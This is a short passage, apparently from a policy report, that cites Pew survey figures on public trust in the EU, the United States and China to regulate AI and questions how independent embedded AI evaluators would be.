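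Neither American nor Chinese regulation of AI has the confidence of most people elsewhere. In early 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. A joint Chinese and American inspectorate might therefore struggle to be seen as legitimate, even if the two governments could agree on one.

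These surveys all predate the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's promises about embedded evaluators, so opinion may have shifted. Their questions about independence were also general. Someone who favours independent experts might think differently about an evaluator that takes free computing from the company it examines or needs the company's permission to publish.
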